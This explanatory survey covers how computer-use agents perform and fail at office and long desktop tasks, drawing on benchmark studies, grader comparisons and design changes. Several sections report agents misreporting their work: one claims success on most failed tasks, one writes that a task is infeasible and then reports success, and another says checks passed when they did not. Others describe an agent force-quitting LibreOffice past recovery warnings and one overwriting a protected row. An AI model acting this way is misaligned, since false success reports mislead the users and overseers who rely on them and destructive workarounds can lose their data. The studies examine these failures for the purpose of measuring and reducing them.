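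However, a working agent has advantages that these tests remove. It has a record of its last action, so it only has to work out whether the action succeeded, not whether it was a click or a drag. It also receives its screenshots in order. If a screenshot is unclear, it can wait and take another, zoom in, or reopen the file.

In other respects the tests are easier than real work. Reviewers kept only the 63% of candidate examples that had one defensible answer, and they rejected pairs in which the second picture didn't clearly show the action's effect. A working agent has to handle these unclear cases too. On a long job it also accumulates many old screenshots, while the tests include only two or three pictures.

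Holo3.1 sorted only about a quarter of the sets correctly, yet its OSWorld score is within three points of Gemini 3.6 Flash's, so a model can evidently do badly on this test and still complete most short tasks. The results are good evidence that models misjudge changes between still pictures, but we can't tell from them how often those misjudgments lead to a wrong file.

### How much is a report of success worth?

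The 349 cases are 87% of the 400 flawed attempts, not of all reports of success, and the strongest models made few flawed attempts. The count also includes every finished attempt that lost points, even if the flaw was small.

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent fully completed 290 of them, or 80.3%. It claimed success 331 times and was right in 267 of those cases, or 80.7%. So its claim of success gave a user almost no more reason to trust the result than its overall success rate did.

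The agent ended 64 of its 71 failures by claiming success. It ran out of steps in six others, and a content filter stopped the last one. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

Agents that claim success less often aren't necessarily right more often when they do. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks* tested this on web tasks that the researchers had made harder. Four of the six agents that read web pages as text declared the task complete in 99% to 100% of their runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of their runs, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. Three agents that used only the screen declared completion in 38% to 51% of their runs, and 65% to 94% of those had failed.

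Agents that work through code also overstate what they have achieved, so misreading the screen can't be the whole explanation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the claims it studied (69.3%) as overstating the success of the task. In one case, an agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default.

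### Do agents know that the file is wrong?

An agent that reports success on a faulty file may not have detected the fault. If it did detect the fault and left it out of the report, the problem is more serious, because reading the screen more accurately or checking more carefully wouldn't make its reports honest. In cases between these two, the agent may notice a problem partway through and lose track of it by the end, or report success only because it usually ends tasks that way.

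On short office tasks, the evidence mostly suggests that the strongest models report success because they don't know the file is wrong. Artificial Analysis found that these models lose points mostly by misreading the screen. An agent that has read 52 as 62 has no reason to mention a problem, because everything it has seen is consistent with its answer.

The attempts that Kumar and colleagues studied are harder to interpret. In 59 of the 71 failures (83%), the agent's written reasoning contained phrases such as "not working" or "different approach". In one Calc task, the agent wrote that it needed to undo its work and try something else, then later reported the task as done and scored zero. In a task outside the office programs, it wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported success, which comes close to misreporting a known failure. In 61 of the 64 false claims of success,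 the agent mentioned no obstacle.

But these remarks don't prove that an agent believed its final result was wrong, because they also appeared in 45% of the successful runs, where the agent had run into trouble and overcome it. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so the agent had more opportunities to make such remarks. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, though they didn't study agents that try to evade monitoring.

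Another stage of their agent suggests that habit is a cause. Before each task, the same model examined the computer and decided whether the task was possible. It correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and never refused a possible one. The model could therefore recognise an impossible task when asked to check for one, but it never declared failure once it had started a task.

The way developers build an agent can make it report success by habit. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined four agent designs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents manage email, calendars and payments through code. Two of the designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, whether or not they had completed the task, so the status showed only that they had finished. The other two sometimes recorded a failure, but they still claimed success in 75.8% of the failed attempts in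 which they recorded a status. The test used old models, such as GPT-4o.

Advani also compared newer models across three kinds of customer service, where the agent chats with a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they falsely claimed success in only 3% of the failed tasks and admitted failure in 79%. This fits the idea that agents usually report a failure when someone gives them clear evidence of it. But only the telecom tasks had this check, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

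An agent's behaviour often doesn't show why it reported success. *Done, But Not Sure* found embodied agents that reported success before they had made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report to get out of the task, and their actions would look the same either way. Researchers could learn more by asking an agent, after it finishes, which parts of the file it is least sure about and comparing its answer with the grader's results. If the agent lists the faulty cells, it must have had doubts that it left out of its report.

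### Can another model catch the error?

A second model can check the first one's work, but if it looks at the same screenshots it may miss the same errors. *OpenComputer* tested this in May 2026 on 120 completed attempts. People judged each attempt, and so did two automatic graders working from the same checklist. One grader was a model that read the agent's reasoning and actions, examined screenshots from the steps it picked out as important, and could ask for more. The other was a set of programs that inspected the application's state and files.

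| Grader | Agreement with people on single requirements | Agreement with people on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 97.3% | 113 of 120 (94%) |
| Model with screenshots | 92.2% | 95 of 120 (79%) |

The gap is much wider for whole tasks because one wrong decision about a requirement can reverse the verdict. Tasks in this benchmark have about seven requirements on average. If errors were independent, a grader that is right 92.2% of the time would get all seven right in 57% of tasks. The model did better than that, so its errors must have clustered in certain tasks. A grader that works from screenshots is likely to struggle when the evidence is small or out of view, as when "alpha beta" sits in one cell.

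The comparison somewhat favours the programs, because the researchers had already used disagreements between the programs and a model judge to find and repair faulty checks. Before these repairs, the programs agreed with people 85.2% of the time, much closer to the model's 79%. The researchers also left out 17 tasks with requirements that programs couldn't check reliably.

Other studies have found better results for model judges. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a judge using screenshots agreed closely with two people on 100 tasks. Their agreement on final results was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the judge's mistakes occurred when one window covered another or when the right result had been visible only briefly. This agreement doesn't prove that the files were right, because the people also worked from a record of the attempt and could have missed the same hidden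 errors.

A judge's design greatly affects how often it accepts failed work. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), earlier model judges passed at least 30% of failed attempts, while a more carefully designed one passed 1% to 8%. *VeriCUA* (2026) found that a checker that could inspect files and other stored information rejected more false claims of success than a model that judged from screenshots.

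Judges can also overrate an agent that sounds confident. Advani found that they rated attempts 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used words such as "successfully", whether or not it had succeeded. Given one real success and one false one, even the best judge would have identified the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These judges read text conversations, but a judge that reads an agent's reasoning about a spreadsheet could make the same mistake.

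A successful last step can mislead a judge in a similar way. In an example from *OSReward* (2026), an agent repeatedly made errors while inserting images into a technical drawing. It then saved the file successfully, and the drawing passed as finished although it was visibly wrong.

Checking programs also make mistakes. In one *OpenComputer* task, an agent had to tag and rate three photos in the photo editor darktable. The agent did everything correctly, but the checking program looked for the tags in the wrong database and marked four of the ten requirements as failed. The model judge passed all ten. Programs also have trouble checking how things look. They can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow, but they may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes, so a person or a model has to look at the picture.

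## Why do errors multiply in long tasks and across applications?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make an error, and one uncorrected error can be enough to spoil the file. Suppose an agent makes an error in a share e of its steps, independently each time, and repairs a share r of those errors before it finishes. Its chance of completing a task of n steps with no error left is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

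With one error per 100 steps, the formula gives these success rates:

| Steps | No errors repaired | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

An agent takes about 30 steps on a typical task in the original OSWorld. On *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of hour-long jobs, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. At the same error rate per step, an agent can therefore do well on short tasks and fail nearly every long one. To complete 90% of the 318-step tasks, it could leave only about one error uncorrected in every 3,000 steps.

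The formula fits some results well. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the long tasks when it sent one action at a time, which corresponds to about 99.4% reliability per step. At that rate it would complete 83% of 30-step tasks, close to the 79% to 83% that the leading agents of the time scored on the original OSWorld.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can overstate how often agents fail at long tasks. On OSWorld-Pro, whose tasks average 9.2 subgoals, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 75.7% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, where most tasks have a single subgoal. If the model had an independent 83.4% chance of completing each subgoal, it would have completed only about 19% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks. The subgoals may be easier than whole OSWorld tasks, and a strong model also repairs many of its errors along the way.

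### Why don't retries fix more errors?

The formula treats errors as random, but many of them recur. If two agents each complete 80% of their tasks, one might fail a random fifth of the tasks each time, while the other always fails the same fifth. With three attempts per task, the first agent completes about 99% of the tasks at least once, and the second still completes 80%.

Real agents make both random and repeated errors. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 98% on the short office tasks from Artificial Analysis. If its misses were random, it would miss the same item again only about 2% of the time. Yet for Terra and three other models, items that the model got wrong in every attempt accounted for 29% to 54% of the lost points. In the line-following tasks, for example, Terra may be misjudging the same crossings each time. Retries can't recover those points. They can recover some of the others, but only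 if someone can tell which attempt was right, and an agent's own report of success is unreliable.

When errors recur, the formula also underestimates how many long tasks an agent completes. An agent might make no errors on half of its tasks and err on 2% of the steps in the other half. It would still average one error per 100 steps, but it would complete about half of its 318-step tasks instead of the 4% the formula predicts.

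Errors can also cause further errors, which makes the formula too optimistic. If an agent is on the wrong sheet when it starts entering 20 figures, it can read, click and type perfectly and still put all 20 in the wrong place.

### How does an agent lose track?

The simplest tracking error is a dropped requirement. Suppose the user wants a heading in Arial at 14 points. The agent changes the font, sees the heading change and moves on without setting the size. The screen shows the new font, but nothing on it shows that the size still needs to be set. The agent has to reread the instruction to find that out, and in a long task the instruction may be hundreds of actions and screenshots back.

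An agent can also forget an earlier state of the program. For example, an agent filling in a sheet named May might open the June sheet to look up a figure. Both sheets have a cell C5, so if the agent then clicks C5 and types without going back, it changes the June sheet.

Agents can also lose facts they read early on. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents often kept such facts only in compressed form in their reasoning. In one task, an agent had to claim travel expenses using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through a long series of steps, but some daily allowances and attachments were wrong by the time it submitted the claim.

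An agent working in several applications must also track which window has keyboard focus and what is on the clipboard. Typed or pasted content goes to the window with focus. On Windows, Alt+Tab normally switches to the previously used window, so the same keys may open Word at one point and an email program at another. Ctrl+V pastes the latest item copied, so an agent that copies a table and then a file name will paste the file name. In Excel, typing in another cell after copying a range usually cancels the copy.

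*WindowsWorld* describes a case in which both matter. An agent had to copy data from Excel into a Word document, but it failed to switch to Word and pasted the data back into Excel. The paper attributes the error to the agent not confirming which window was active before it used the clipboard. If the copied cells are still selected, pasting leaves the sheet looking the same, and the agent may conclude that the paste worked. If a different cell is selected, the paste may overwrite other data.

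### How much harder are tasks with several applications?

*WindowsWorld*, which appeared in April 2026, has 181 tasks in 17 Windows applications. A language model proposed tasks for 16 occupations, such as accountant, and people removed the unclear or impractical ones. Excel is used in 73 tasks, Word in 40 and PowerPoint in 18. About 78% of the tasks involve more than one application, often an Office program and an email program.

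Gemini 3 Flash did best. The table shows its results with a screenshot and an accessibility tree:

| Type of task | Tasks | Fewest steps an expert needs | Step limit | Subgoals reached | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 39 | 9.7 | 15 | 67.5% | 35.9% |
| Several applications in sequence | 80 | 18.1 | 25 | 49.2% | 17.5% |
| Several applications, with decisions on the way | 50 | 27.8 | 40 | 38.6% | 14.0% |

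The other 12 tasks were impossible, for instance because a file didn't exist, and the agent handled two of them correctly.

Tasks with several applications are also longer, so the researchers compared single-application and multi-application tasks of similar length. An expert would need 10.9 steps on average for the single-application group and 11.3 for the multi-application group. Agents completed 46.2% of the single-application tasks and 14.3% of the multi-application tasks, and they reached 65.7% and 35.1% of the subgoals, respectively. This suggests that switching applications is difficult in itself. But the completion rates could come from groups as small as 13 and 7 tasks, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

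The risk of failure may also rise during a task, rather than stay constant as in the simple formula. With screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash failed at the first subgoal in 23% of its multi-application attempts. Of the attempts that got past it, 34% failed at the second subgoal, and 42% of the remainder failed at the third. The pattern was less regular for other agents. Step limits may have contributed to the rise, because they allow only about one and a half times as many steps as an expert needs, and a few detours can use up the spare ones.

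Failed attempts tended to be long. On the tasks with decisions, Gemini 3 Flash took about 14 more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. It apparently kept working for some time after something went wrong.

The low scores overstate how badly agents handle office work in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the possible tasks when given a screenshot and a tree, even those in a single application, although it had scored 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified. The gap is so large that the program around the model probably contributed to it. All the general models had to write their actions as the same kind of mouse and keyboard code, and a coordinate mismatch could have made nearly every click miss.

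The main test also used Chinese instructions, and the agents had trouble typing Chinese because the test program sent text one keystroke at a time and the Windows tool for entering Chinese characters sometimes intercepted the keystrokes. Using screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash completed 17.1% of the tasks with Chinese instructions and 20.0% with English instructions.

### What goes wrong in tasks that take hours?

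The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are closer to real jobs. They use 31 websites built for them, including email, banking and team chat, and filled with consistent records. Some tasks change while the agent is working, for example when a new email arrives. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. The table shows six models' best results from June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps.

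| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

When Claude Opus 4.8 failed to complete a task, it still earned about 43% of the marks on average. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more marks than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks, so it more often did part of the work without finishing.

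Agents fail more often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that would take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones.

But short tasks could be hard too. On 44% of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, the agents averaged below 30% of the marks. They averaged above 70% on only 11% of these tasks. Some of the short tasks depend on quick reactions or on checking an edited image or video, which people find easy.

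The researchers read the agents' trajectories and describe five kinds of failure, without giving counts:

- Missed information: the agent overlooks a requirement or a new message, or goes ahead when it should ask the user.
- Bad timing: the agent clicks where a moving pop-up was in the last screenshot, after the pop-up has moved.
- Weak knowledge of the subject: the agent builds a plausible 3D model of a bracket from an engineering drawing, but the geometry is wrong.
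- Poor checking: the agent submits a form without checking the fields, or notices a problem and doesn't fix it.
- Forgetting: the agent loses details that it gathered earlier.

Two agents failed the same spreadsheet task in different ways. The task was to record approved purchases in a workbook while team-chat messages kept changing the rules. One message overrode an earlier rule, and a later correction changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook's structure intact but lost track of the messages and missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

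A slide task in WPS required Morph, an effect that turns one slide smoothly into the next. GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered images instead. Claude Opus 4.7 searched the menus and edited by hand, but its pictures only approximated the effect.

Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. That could be enough for an agent that makes few errors, but these agents left errors in at least four-fifths of the tasks, so they evidently missed many or gave up on them. In the formula, their r was far below nine in ten.

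An agent can cause new damage when it tries to get past an obstacle. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. A person who did this could lose unsaved work.

The agents could also use a terminal, so these results don't measure clicking and typing alone. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces or direct file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and the same share on the graphical interface. Many of the tasks also don't involve office programs, so the scores aren't error rates for Excel, Word or PowerPoint.

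Newer models do better. Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent benchmarks, lists a best result of 32.0% of tasks completed, by Muse Spark 1.3. It also lists partial scores above 75%, so a reported score above 60% on this benchmark is almost certainly a partial score. Epoch AI avoids the confusion by charting only the share of tasks completed in full. Steel.dev's rankings are approximate because its list mixes companies' own results with independent ones, and the runs used different versions of the benchmark and different step limits.

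### What happens when familiar tasks become longer?

When two benchmarks are compared, the software, subject and grader differ as well as the task length. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, instead started with 100 OSWorld tasks and had an AI system make each one harder over four rounds. The system analyzed how three models had performed, then added requirements such as more objects to change, values that depend on each other, or an extra feature. Each new task had to keep the central demand of the original. For example, a task to format one paragraph might become a task to format several paragraphs differently and leave the others unchanged.

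The table shows the results for Kimi K2.6, one of the three models. The last three columns are partial scores, except in the starting round, where each task was scored as pass or fail.

| Round | Tasks completed | Average steps | Calc | Impress | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89% | 12.5 | 77.8% | 94.1% | 84.6% |
| 1 | 41% | 23.7 | 68.3% | 83.4% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 32% | 33.2 | 62.5% | 78.0% | 59.6% |
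| 3 | 22% | 39.9 | 49.3% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 19% | 41.8 | 44.9% | 56.2% | 52.8% |

Completion rates fell for two models that had no influence on the new tasks, from 73% to 16% for Qwen3.7-Plus and from 68% to 18% for GPT-5.5. The tasks therefore weren't aimed only at the weaknesses of the three models that the system studied.

Task length explains little of the first drop in completion rates. If Kimi K2.6 had stayed as reliable per step as it was at the start, it would have completed about 80% of the tasks in round 1, but it completed 41%. Part of the drop may come from stricter or faulty grading, because the researchers replaced OSWorld's graders after the starting round with new ones that an AI system wrote. People agreed with the new graders on 84% of 400 attempts by Kimi K2.6.

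After round 1, the results fit the formula much better. Kimi K2.6 completed 41% of tasks at 23.7 steps, so the formula predicts 21% at 41.8 steps, and the model completed 19%. The close match may be partly luck, because the same calculation for Seed 2.1 Pro predicts 25% in round 4 and that model completed only 13%. The tasks were also becoming more varied as they got longer. For instance, the number of different Calc operations in the benchmark rose from 27 to 92, so agents had to use more features that they may not have known well.

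The agents also had a limit of 50 steps throughout. Kimi K2.6 averaged 41.8 steps in the last round, so the limit probably ended many attempts that could still have succeeded.

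## Which changes in design reduce the errors?

A change in design can reduce errors in long tasks by lowering the error rate per step, cutting the number of steps, or raising the share of errors that the agent repairs. Letting the agent edit the file with code lowers both the error rate and the number of steps, and it is the change with the best evidence. Checks raise the share of errors that get repaired, but so far they have caught fewer errors than one might hope.

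### Does an accessibility tree help?

Giving the agent an accessibility tree should prevent some pointing and reading errors, because the agent can then pick a control by name and read its label as text.

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GUI-360°*, using Word, Excel and PowerPoint for Windows. They had an agent carry out requests based on search queries, forum posts and help pages, and kept the runs that succeeded. They then gave each tested model the request and the screen from one step of a run, and the model had to predict the next action. The model received either a screenshot alone or a screenshot with numbered controls and a matching list of those controls. The table shows the percentage of steps each model got right.

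| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.1 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 | 39.2 |
| o3 | 17.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 8.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| The same Qwen model, trained on such steps | 50.1 | 25.8 |

The list of on-screen controls helped the large general models a great deal but hurt the small trained Qwen model, possibly because the list is long. An Excel screen in this data has about 410 controls on average, while a PowerPoint screen has 64. With the list, Qwen's score fell from 45.1% to 7.4% in Excel, but only from 56.5% to 35.0% in PowerPoint. It still chose the right type of action 84.8% of the time, so most of its errors were in choosing the control or the value.

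The test probably overstates how much the list helps. The agent that produced the runs also relied on accessibility data, so the successful runs tend to be ones where that data was good. The correct positions come from the same data. The older models also had a lot to gain because they often clicked in the wrong place. When Mu and colleagues described in words what to click, GPT-5 hit the target only 25.3% of the time. A December 2026 model that rarely misclicks has much less room to improve.

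A tree also can't help with controls it leaves out. *UFO2* (2025) describes a Windows agent from Microsoft that normally relies on accessibility data. On 154 Windows tasks, more than 62% of the agent's failures came from controls it couldn't detect. LibreOffice was a particular problem because it doesn't follow the accessibility standards closely.

The developers then added OmniParser, a program that finds controls in the screenshot. On a second set of 49 tasks, mostly in Microsoft Office, the agent with OpenAI's o1 completed 12 tasks with accessibility data, 7 with OmniParser alone and 14 with both. With GPT-4o, using both was no better than using accessibility data alone. OmniParser added about one second per step, while the model took about ten seconds to respond. OmniParser is a poor substitute for accessibility data, especially in spreadsheets. Mu and colleagues found that its second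 version located 59% of the controls on PowerPoint screens but only 22% on Excel screens.

Showing the agent less of the screen can also help. *UFO2* tested OpenAI's Operator as a component of its system, giving it a picture of only the application in use instead of the whole desktop. Operator's success rate on the 154 tasks rose from 20.8% to 26.0%. But another part of the system split each request into simpler subtasks and added tips, so the narrower picture may account for only some of the gain.

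Zooming in is the obvious fix when a digit or an icon is too small. In tests, Li and colleagues more than doubled one grounding model's hit rate by cropping the screenshot and searching again. Each zoom requires another picture and often another call to the model, and it can cut off the column headers. The tests used single targets, so they don't show how many finished files zooming would save from errors.

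Developers who can train the model can also teach it to locate controls more accurately. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 79,000 examples of locating controls in Office, and its hit rate rose from 35.8% to 82.3%. In Excel it rose from 26.8% to 79.2%. All the documents came from 66 templates, so the test screens probably looked much like the training ones, and the gain on a company's own documents could be smaller.

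### Are keyboard commands surer than clicks?

In Excel, an agent can select C5 without clicking on it by typing "C5" into the Name box and pressing Enter. Typing "G3:G58" there selects 56 cells, which would otherwise take a long drag, or a click, a scroll and a Shift-click. If the agent then types the formula for the first row and presses Ctrl+Enter, Excel fills all 56 cells and adjusts the relative references in each row.

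An agent that types a cell's address instead of clicking the cell doesn't have to work out where the cell is on the screen. This should help a lot with selecting ranges, because dragging is so unreliable. But an agent that has mistaken column B for column C will still type the wrong address, just as it would have clicked the wrong cell. The keyboard focus also has to be in the right place, or "C5" could end up as text in a cell.

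There is little direct evidence on how much keyboard commands help. On OSWorld-Pro, MiniMax M3 did much better with the keyboard than with clicks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with it. The models chose when to use the keyboard, so the keyboard itself may not have caused these differences. Still, the results suggest that keyboard commands help most when the agent's aim is bad.

Designers can go further by giving the agent ready-made commands for common jobs. *UFO2* added 12 of these for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, such as selecting a paragraph, reordering the columns of a table and saving in another format. The agent could combine them with clicks. On the 49 tasks, its success rate rose from 16.3% to 22.4% with GPT-4o and to 24.5% with o1, a gain of only three or four tasks.

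The reduction in steps was clearer, at least for o1. On tasks that it completed both ways, o1's average fell from 16.0 steps to 6.6, while GPT-4o's fell only from 13.8 to 12.9. One task was to export an Excel file as CSV, a plain-text format. Through the screen, the agent took five steps to open the dialog, choose the format and confirm. With the command, it took one step and didn't have to click Save in a dialog. Such commands can therefore prevent path errors and some checking errors as well as bad clicks, but someone has to write and maintain them for every program.

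Written instructions take less work to produce. *UFO2* reports gains of about three to four percentage points from 34 help documents, but the developers had tailored the documents to the benchmark's tasks. Stronger models may gain less, since GPT-5.4 worked faster but succeeded hardly more often when Zhou and colleagues spelled out the steps.

### When is code better than the screen?

As mentioned earlier, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher when Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with three tools: one to run code, one to view an image and one to finish. Their scores rose even though some briefs still named actions in the Office interface, such as Cut (Ctrl+X).

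Code was also much cheaper than the browser. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On the longer banking tasks, code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and about 90% for GPT-6 Luna. For strong models on short tasks, the lower cost is therefore a stronger reason to use code than the extra accuracy.

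The comparison by Zhou and colleagues seems to contradict this. On their 440 desktop tasks, the best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1%, while the best agent that worked through commands passed 48.2%. The gap is wider when the model stays the same, since GPT-5.4 passed only 24.3% through commands. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed 24.3% through commands.

The two studies gave the agents different tools. Artificial Analysis let them write any program. Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare two ways of operating an application, not to test programming, so they allowed changes only through a fixed set of commands from the CLI-Anything project. An agent could use the command line to find and run these commands and to inspect the results, but it couldn't edit the file directly. If a command was missing or didn't work as documented, the agent was often stuck.

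Many commands were missing or faulty, and the original set could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the grader's checks. The researchers traced 93.8% of a sample of 80 failed attempts to missing or faulty commands. In *DocOps*, too, GPT-5.5 did far worse when Jiang and colleagues limited it to a fixed set of document commands.

Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 compare the commands with the grader's checks, one by one, and add whatever was missing. The table shows the pass rates in percent before and after these additions.

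| Setup | Spreadsheets | Documents | Slides | All 440 tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 51.3 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 456 seconds |
| Original commands, GPT-5.5 | 47.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 188 seconds |
| Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 | 41.7 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 69.3 | 163 seconds |

The repaired commands did better than the screen overall, but the researchers knew what the grader would check when they made the repairs. A user can't know this for a task that nobody has graded, so 69.3% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

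Spreadsheets are the odd result. The drop from 47.2% to 41.7% is only two tasks out of 36 and could be chance, but the agent still completed seven fewer tasks with the repaired commands than through the screen. After the repairs, the commands could in principle satisfy every check, so missing commands no longer explain the failures well. The agent probably chose the wrong commands or combined them badly. It also had to supply names and defaults that an application normally fills in for a person.

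Designers can reduce errors by letting an agent write code when it has access to the file, and keeping the screen for features that are hard to edit with code, such as the SmartArt diagrams and design themes in PPT-Eval. Code removes most pointing and path errors and lets the agent read exact values, but the agent can still add up the wrong rows.

### Which checks catch errors?

An agent that checks its work by looking at the screen again may repeat its original misreading. A better check gets the information in a different way, such as by reopening the saved file and reading its contents, recalculating the formulas, or comparing the file with the original.

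The most detailed measurement comes from *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a July 2026 study by the company Leni of its own product. In this system, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook with openpyxl, the Python library that leaves formulas uncalculated. The check works as follows:

1. LibreOffice recalculates the whole workbook.
2. A separate program reads the values back from the saved file.
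3. A small model, trained for this job, compares the values with the user's request.
4. If it flags a problem, Claude tries to fix it, and the small model checks again. The system allows two rounds.

The check ran on 397 spreadsheet tasks, and in 40 of them the file was wrong. It flagged 8 of those 40 files and no correct ones. Claude repaired 6 of the 8, which raised the overall score by 1.5 points to 91.25%.

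The paper gives a formula for when such a check is worthwhile. Applied to whole files, the change in the success rate is

(1 − p)cr − pfb

where p is the share of files that are right before the check, c the share of errors it catches, and r the share of those that the agent repairs. The second part covers the harm: f is the share of correct files that the check flags by mistake, and b is the share of those that the agent then breaks. In Leni's test, f was zero and the gain was about 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5%. If the check had also flagged 5% of the correct files, and Claude had broken half of those, the loss would have been about 2.2 points and the check would have done more harm than good.

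The weak part is c, the share of errors the check catches. If the check had caught every error and Claude had still repaired three-quarters of them, Claude would have fixed 30 files instead of 6. Recalculation reveals a formula that gives an unexpected result, such as an error message or a value in the wrong format. It doesn't by itself reveal a formula that correctly adds up the wrong rows. To catch that error, the model has to understand the request and the workbook, which the agent had already failed to do. This may explain many of the 32 errors the check missed, although the company hasn't yet sorted them by cause.

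The choice of checker also seems to matter. When Claude compared the values itself, the number of rescued files fell from 6 to 2. The paper attributes this to models defending their own work. But the result comes from a single run, and the small model was specially trained as well as independent. A test with another large model as the checker would help separate the effects of training and independence.

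The product scored 11 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and 9.5 of those points came from better instructions and the surrounding software rather than from the checks. The company estimates that each check by the small model costs about a tenth as much as a call to the large one, but it did not measure the delay the checks add.

A second study, *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that recalculating helps, but only if the agent acts on what it finds. In the study, 24 agents built workbooks for valuing companies, again with Python. One test checked whether the balance sheet balanced, with total assets equal to liabilities plus equity in every forecast year. Agents that recalculated in at least half of their tasks failed this test on 22.6% of the workbooks they completed, compared with 32.2% for agents that recalculated less often.

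This is only a correlation, since better models may both recalculate more and make fewer accounting errors. There are also clear exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which recalculated every time and still failed on 40% of its workbooks. In its financial model of General Motors, it could see a gap in the balance sheet that grew to about $61 billion by the last forecast year. It used its final turns on an error in the interest calculation and ran out of turns before it found the cause of the gap.

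Other agents built checks but didn't use them properly. One workbook for Verizon had a sheet of checks that would have shown "FAIL" five times, but the agent never calculated the sheet. Step 3.7 Flash reported that all final checks had passed, but they evidently tested something else, because the workbook had 14 Excel errors and failed 13 of the grader's 22 basic tests.

Excel normally recalculates by itself, so a GUI agent would gain little from the recalculation part of Leni's system. It could gain more from the second part, which is reading the saved file in another way. The agent can also add a check to the workbook, such as a cell that subtracts liabilities and equity from assets and should show zero.

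Comparing the file before and after the edit is a simple check that catches different errors. For Supplies.xlsx, a program could list every cell that changed, which should be only C5. If C6 is also listed, the agent has clicked or typed in the wrong place, and the agent can see this without reading numbers from a screenshot. An empty list means the edit never reached the file. The comparison doesn't show whether 200 is the right total, and on a large job the list may be too long to review. Graders already compare files this way, but none of these studies measured how many errors an agent would fix if it had the list before finishing.

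### Repairing the software between the model and the application

Some errors that look like the model's fault come from the program that takes its screenshots and carries out its clicks. Shao, Liu and colleagues examined 40 open-source programs of this kind in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026). They started with about 2,000 problem reports and confirmed 99 defects from developers' fixes or by reproducing the failure. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 programs and ended up with 335 confirmed failures, which they sorted into 11 patterns.

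Nine in ten programs had at least two types of defect. Most of the failures (86.6%) involved wrong behaviour, and in 119 cases nothing crashed or stopped to reveal it. These examples would matter in office work:

| Defect | Program | Likely effect in an Office file | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a 1920 by 1080 screen | Clevrr-Computer | Clicks select the wrong cells | Read the real screen size |
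| Scrolls 500 pixels when the model asks for 200 | autoMate | The agent skips rows | Pass on the requested amount |
| Drops spaces during fast typing | Clevrr-Computer | Words run together | Read the text back |
| Reports success before the screen has changed | cua | The agent plans from an old picture | Wait until the screen is stable |
| Closes an open menu by taking a screenshot | computer_use_ootb | The agent reopens the menu forever | Stop after repeated actions with no progress |
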